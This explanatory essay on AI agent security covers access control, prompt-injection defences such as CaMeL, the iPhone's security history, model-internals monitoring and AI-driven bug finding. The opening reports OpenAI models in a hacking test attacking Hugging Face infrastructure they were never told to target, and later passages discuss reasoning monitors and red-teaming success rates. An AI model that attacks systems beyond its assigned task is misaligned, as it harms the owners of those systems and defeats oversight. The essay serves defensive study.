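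The incident is also a poor guide to how an ordinary office agent behaves. The models were working on a hacking test without the usual restraints, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. These details are relevant to how Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, presented the case at Black Hat in August 2026. He said that "fully automated offensive attacks are real now", as Fowler (2026) reports in *AI agents are teaming up. People should too*. Fowler also writes that the agents attacked without any human prompting. People had told them to hack, though not to attack Hugging Face.

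### Does access management need rethinking?

A sceptic could say that companies already know how to deal with unpredictable workers, since people make mistakes, fall for tricks and sometimes steal. Security teams manage these risks by giving each user or program only the access its task requires (least privilege), logging who did what, and keeping the power to revoke access.

Joseph Carson drew a similar lesson from the keynote in a commentary for SC Media (2023). He described an agent as just another identity that needs access, and asked whether least privilege should apply to it. No report quotes Markstedter saying this, though readers could easily take it for her recommendation. Carson was chief security scientist at Delinea, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts.

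Both 2026 cases give the sceptic some support, because neither failure shows that the established principles are wrong. Least privilege would have stopped the theft in the Azure DevOps demonstration. OpenAI had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misconduct but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

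theCUBE Research's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) points out that an agent can have proper authorisation and still take a risky action. For instance, it may have good reason to open two applications but do harm by moving data from one to the other. Employees can do this too, but agents differ partly in how fast they act. Hugging Face's investigators had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. Revoking an employee's access after an afternoon of suspicious activity may be soon enough, but an agent can do a great deal in that time. OpenAI now expects staff to halt an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

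Logs are also less useful when an agent uses a person's account. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the reviewer's permissions covered everything the agent did, so its actions looked authorised. Forrester reports that the recommended design is delegation, in which the agent acts on a person's behalf under its own identity instead of impersonating them. An investigator can then distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, and an administrator can give the agent less access than the user has.

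Requiring a person to approve every step would remove the autonomy that Markstedter says makes agents useful. theCUBE Research proposes requiring approval only above a certain level of risk, so an agent might open a support ticket freely but need permission to delete live data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may approve these requests without reading them, which leaves only the appearance of oversight.

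Markstedter's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form than she gave it. The old principles are still valid, but companies have to apply them to individual actions during the work, not just when they set up an account. The Forum describes one version, adaptive least privilege, in which an agent receives a permission when a task needs it and loses it straight afterwards. It lists this as an open research question, partly because recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, need the same access repeatedly.

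Some designs try to stop injected text from steering the agent at all. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A separate interpreter then blocks any step that breaks a fixed policy, so the protection doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack. Willison thinks such designs can help developers, but not people who do their own connecting of tools from different makers.

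Common standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, and proposes a project to adapt existing frameworks, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST partly agrees with the sceptic, since it plans to build on current access management. The draft drew over 600 formal responses. In November one of its authors was still due to discuss the feedback and next steps, according to the listing for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

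Industry has made more progress on verifying which agent is making a request than on deciding what that agent may do. Forrester considers verification the easier problem. For deciding what agents may do, it describes rules that specify a purpose and a limit, such as allowing an agent to spend up to $300 on kitchenware. Okta, Microsoft and Ping Identity had just introduced frameworks for managing agents' identities, but the standards these products rely on were unfinished or less than a year old. Many organisations told Forrester that they were waiting for the standards to settle before fully adopting them.

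## What Markstedter asks of security researchers

Markstedter told her audience that their job was to understand the technology and "find creative ways to break it", Channel Futures reported. Other reports mostly paraphrase her more specific requests. According to SC Media, she challenged the industry to build AI equivalents of Ghidra and IDA, which analysts use to reverse-engineer ordinary programs. Crouse adds that she recommended following research on "explainable AI", meaning methods meant to show how a model reaches its decisions. (Crouse incorrectly describes it as a look into a model's training data.) In 2024 she wanted security teams to work more closely with data scientists, because the new attacks require knowledge of both fields.

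Her reason, as quoted by TechRadar, was that "you can't find vulnerabilities in a system that you don't fully understand". Taken literally, this is wrong. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) describes a public platform, run by Gray Swan, where people try to make AI agents break their rules. Zou reports a 100% success rate across 50 agents but only one violation in every 25 chats, so the first figure must mean that every agent failed at least once. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. An attacker can therefore find vulnerabilities through persistence and by reusing attacks that worked elsewhere. Understanding matters more for fixing them, since someone who has blocked one malicious sentence needs to know why it worked to predict whether the next one will.

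Markstedter closed the keynote with a choice between showing that all-access agents are too risky and making them safe, but the same research often does both. Aim Security's work on EchoLeak, for example, exposed a danger and led Microsoft to fix it. The choice also leaves out agents with limited access, which are often the sensible answer.

Jeff Moss asked researchers to influence the law, but none of the reports describes Markstedter doing so. According to Dark Reading's *Black Hat Opens With Call to Steer AI From Predictions to Policy* (2023), Moss saw a chance for professionals to help write the rules, for example on who should answer for an algorithm's decisions.

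### The first iPhone

Markstedter's main precedent was the first iPhone. She recalled that "everything was running as root", meaning with unlimited rights over the device, and that the phone had no sandboxing, which confines a program to its own files and functions. Jailbreakers, who break Apple's restrictions on their own phones, then kept the company busy adding defences, and she said this "sparked a wave of security".

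The early history supports her. In *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone*, Miller, Honoroff and Mason (2007) examined the phone within three weeks of its release. Every process that handled data from the network ran as root. Programs sat at the same memory addresses every time they ran, and the phone would execute code from an area meant for data, so an attacker could reliably exploit a bug. The researchers found one in the Safari browser by fuzzing, or feeding a program malformed data until it crashes. They built a web page that copied a visitor's text messages, contacts, call history and voicemail information to their server.

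Markstedter also said that the phone was "riddled with critical bugs". The paper doesn't establish that, because Miller and colleagues needed only one bug. They also credited Apple with shrinking the attack surface, since the phone ran no third-party apps, had no Flash player and accepted no incoming network connections. Apple had worked on keeping attackers out but had done very little about what happened once they got in.

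Independent Security Evaluators, the researchers' firm, says Apple patched the flaws they reported. Apple took longer to change the phone's design. Cult of Mac reported that firmware 1.1.3 moved most major apps out of the root account but put them all in one shared account, so an attacker who took over one app still endangered the rest. By 2012 the phone had sandboxing and randomised memory addresses, and it ran only code with an approved signature. Threatpost's *Five Years Later, the iPhone’s Legacy is Secure* (2012) credits researchers and jailbreakers with pushing Apple to add such protections.

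That is a journalist's judgement, and Apple had its own motive. Miller and colleagues thought one of the original restrictions existed to protect AT&T's exclusive right to sell service for the phone, which jailbreakers threatened. When an agent forwards a customer's invoices to a thief, the customer bears most of the loss, so an AI company may feel less pressure than Apple did.

The later defences are strong. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the protection introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025. The system attaches a secret tag to each small block of memory, and the processor refuses any access that carries the wrong tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a buffer overflow fails when it reaches the next block. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so a program cannot reach new data through an old reference. Apple's own attackers worked on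 the design from 2020 to 2025, much as Markstedter would have wanted. By Apple's own account, they could not rebuild any of the earlier real attacks they tried against it.

Attackers still get into iPhones, but they need more steps than in 2007, when a flaw in Safari was enough. iVerify, a phone security company, analysed two attacks from 2026 called Coruna and DarkSword. Both began with a flaw in Safari, then bypassed a check on the program's memory pointers, escaped the browser's sandbox and attacked the core of the operating system.

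The obvious objection to the comparison is that no single patch will stop prompt injection. Programmers can fix a bug in Safari by finding and correcting the faulty lines of code, then sending the update to every phone, but there is no faulty line to correct when a model treats an email as an instruction.

This objection is correct but incomplete, because patching was only part of how the iPhone improved. Miller and colleagues also recommended running apps without root privileges, keeping each app away from the others' data, randomising memory and never letting the same memory be both writable and executable. All four measures limit what an attacker can do with the bugs that remain, and this kind of containment also applies to agents. A model that can't tell instructions from data does less damage if it can reach only one project's files.

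Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives a recent example. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze these templates in the browser's privileged process instead of fixing each case. When it later had AI models attack the browser, its logs recorded many attempts to escape this way, and the frozen templates stopped them.

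An April 2026 blog post, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, is more pessimistic about such defences, arguing that agents make "tedious mitigations useless" because an agent can keep improving an attack without getting bored. This is a good argument against defences that only use up an attacker's time, but a weaker one against a defence that removes the attack route, as Mozilla's did.

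Containment limits an agent's usefulness more than it limited the iPhone's. Miller and colleagues wanted the browser to have no access to email, a restriction few users would have noticed. An office agent, however, may have to read a supplier's website and then answer the supplier's email. An attacker who takes control of it can misuse its web and email access without breaking out of containment.

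### A decompiler for a model

A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions and usually discards the comments and most of the names. Ghidra and IDA help an analyst work backwards by identifying where functions begin and end, which functions call which, and where the program stores its data. A decompiler writes approximate source code. If the instructions load a number, compare it with 10 and jump elsewhere when it is larger, the decompiler can write "if the count is greater than 10". The original name "count" may be lost, but the decompiler can recover the rule because every instruction has a fixed, documented meaning.

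A language model also has source code, which is fairly short and consists largely of instructions for multiplying tables of numbers. Recovering it would tell an analyst little, because a model that obeys a malicious email and one that ignores it can run the same code. They differ in their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. In a simplified layer, the output is y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W and b hold the weights and f is a fixed function. Nobody wrote a rule about emails and translated it into W, so a decompiler has no original text to reconstruct. An analyst can instead record the numbers inside the model as it runs and look for patterns that go with particular behaviour.

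Celebi, a system from the security company CyCraft, does this for a narrow purpose. Conference Intel's *Clue-Driven Reverse Engineering by LLM in Real-World Malware Analysis* (2025) summarises CyCraft's talk about it at Black Hat. Celebi uses a language model to reverse engineer malicious programs and watches the model for signs that it is making things up. It monitors two things:

- The attention heads, which are the parts of the model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones.
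- The probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token.

If a model naming a disguised Windows function gives one name a probability of 95%, it has probably found good evidence, but if it gives five names 20% each, whichever it prints is close to a guess. Catching the guess early matters because the model uses its account of one function to explain the functions that call it, so an early mistake spreads. CyCraft tested Celebi on malware from the hacking group APT41, with more than 800 functions whose names had been removed. Celebi did better than the conventional bottom-up method for the computing it used, and it resisted prompt injections planted in malware to fool AI analysts. These are the developer's results, reported at second hand.

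Such monitoring can alert a security analyst to an answer that needs checking. It can't confirm that the other answers are correct, because a model may assign 95% probability to a wrong name. It also doesn't reveal a rule that the analyst could read and correct, as a decompiler would. The analyst also needs access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models rarely give customers.

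Detectors of hidden instructions have similar limits. In machine learning, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic's probes cut the success of both automated coding attackers by about 78% but stopped neither. Zenity Labs (2026), which built a classifier of malicious input from a model's internals, raises the question of how well such a detector works on inputs unlike its training examples. This matters because attackers have every reason to supply such inputs.

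Ordinary reverse engineering has proved more useful than Markstedter's request might suggest, because much of an agent is ordinary software. Analysts can study the code of its connectors, filters and permission checks. Zenity Labs took apart Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and Recon's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (2026) announced a talk on reverse engineering the security architecture of Anthropic's Claude. Such work can show researchers what a hijacked model could reach, even if they can't explain why the model followed the attacker's instructions.

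### Jobs, and who finds the flaws

Markstedter told her audience that the security industry had grown with every major change in technology and would grow with this one, though Crouse notes that she also said she couldn't predict the future. She warned individual professionals, "An AI might not replace you, but security professionals with AI skills can". In BizTech's corrected text, she distinguishes between people who understand AI systems well enough to protect them and people who use AI to speed up their own work.

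In the same session, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a two-year contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically, an early sign of how AI would change security researchers' work. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the finalists found 86% of the planted flaws in the last round, up from 37% a year earlier.

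By spring 2026 the effect on real software was large. Mozilla fixed 76 security bugs in Firefox in March and 423 in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Mozilla's text confirms the April figure but gives only a range of 60–70 for February and March. The March and 2025 figures come from Willison (2026), who transcribed the labels on Mozilla's chart.

Of the 423 bugs, 271 came from one evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, and says roughly a third of those came from Mythos, a third from other models, and a third from older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla's AI system therefore accounted for about 345 bugs, or four in five. Anthropic had begun sending Mozilla bugs in February, so March is not a clean baseline.

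The jump came partly from clearing a backlog that included bugs 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, but it doesn't build working attacks to confirm such ratings, and an attacker would usually have to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Later figures are hard to compare. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 167 security patches in Firefox 159, released in October. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was by then publishing a separate advisory for each memory bug it found internally, instead of grouping them as before. They warn against using such counts to measure security.

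More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort to fix the bugs, and others built the system, sorted its reports and tested the repairs. Smaller projects were also under strain. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, as saying that he receives security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. In May 2025, Stenberg had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. A year later, his wife was worried about his working hours, and he found the reports better than ever.

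Security experts disagree about whether AI is replacing the people who look for flaws. Sean Heelan, who used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the Linux kernel in May 2025, wrote that machines would make experts much more efficient but were not about to replace them. o3 had found the flaw in only one of 100 runs. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, argued in 2026 that vulnerability research "is cooked". He expected that within months a substantial share of important discoveries, perhaps most, would come from pointing an agent at source code and asking it to find flaws.

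Ptacek's view of discovery holds up better than Heelan's, at least for software whose source code is available. Heelan based his on a much weaker model, and Mozilla describes its basic prompt as little more than telling the model that a piece of code contains a bug and asking it to find it. People are still involved in the search, though. Mozilla (2026) credited named outside researchers, one of them at OpenAI, with flaws fixed in August, but didn't state what tools they used. The answer is also less clear for compiled programs that their makers have deliberately scrambled. Quarkslab, a security company, gave agents a series of hardened Arm programs and asked them to recover hidden text. It concluded that a customer who thought AI had made such protection useless was neither right nor entirely wrong.

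Markstedter's remark about colleagues with AI skills fits this evidence only in part. If a one-line prompt finds serious bugs, skill at prompting matters little. But to make the results usable, Mozilla's engineers had to build a system that tests each suspected bug, removes duplicates and passes the rest to the right person, and they had to adapt it to Firefox's code and procedures. That work draws on long experience of the software as much as on knowledge of AI.

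Her forecast of growth looks right about the amount of work, but bug counts don't measure employment. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day. The kernel project brought in more maintainers to handle them, while at curl, Stenberg worked longer hours.
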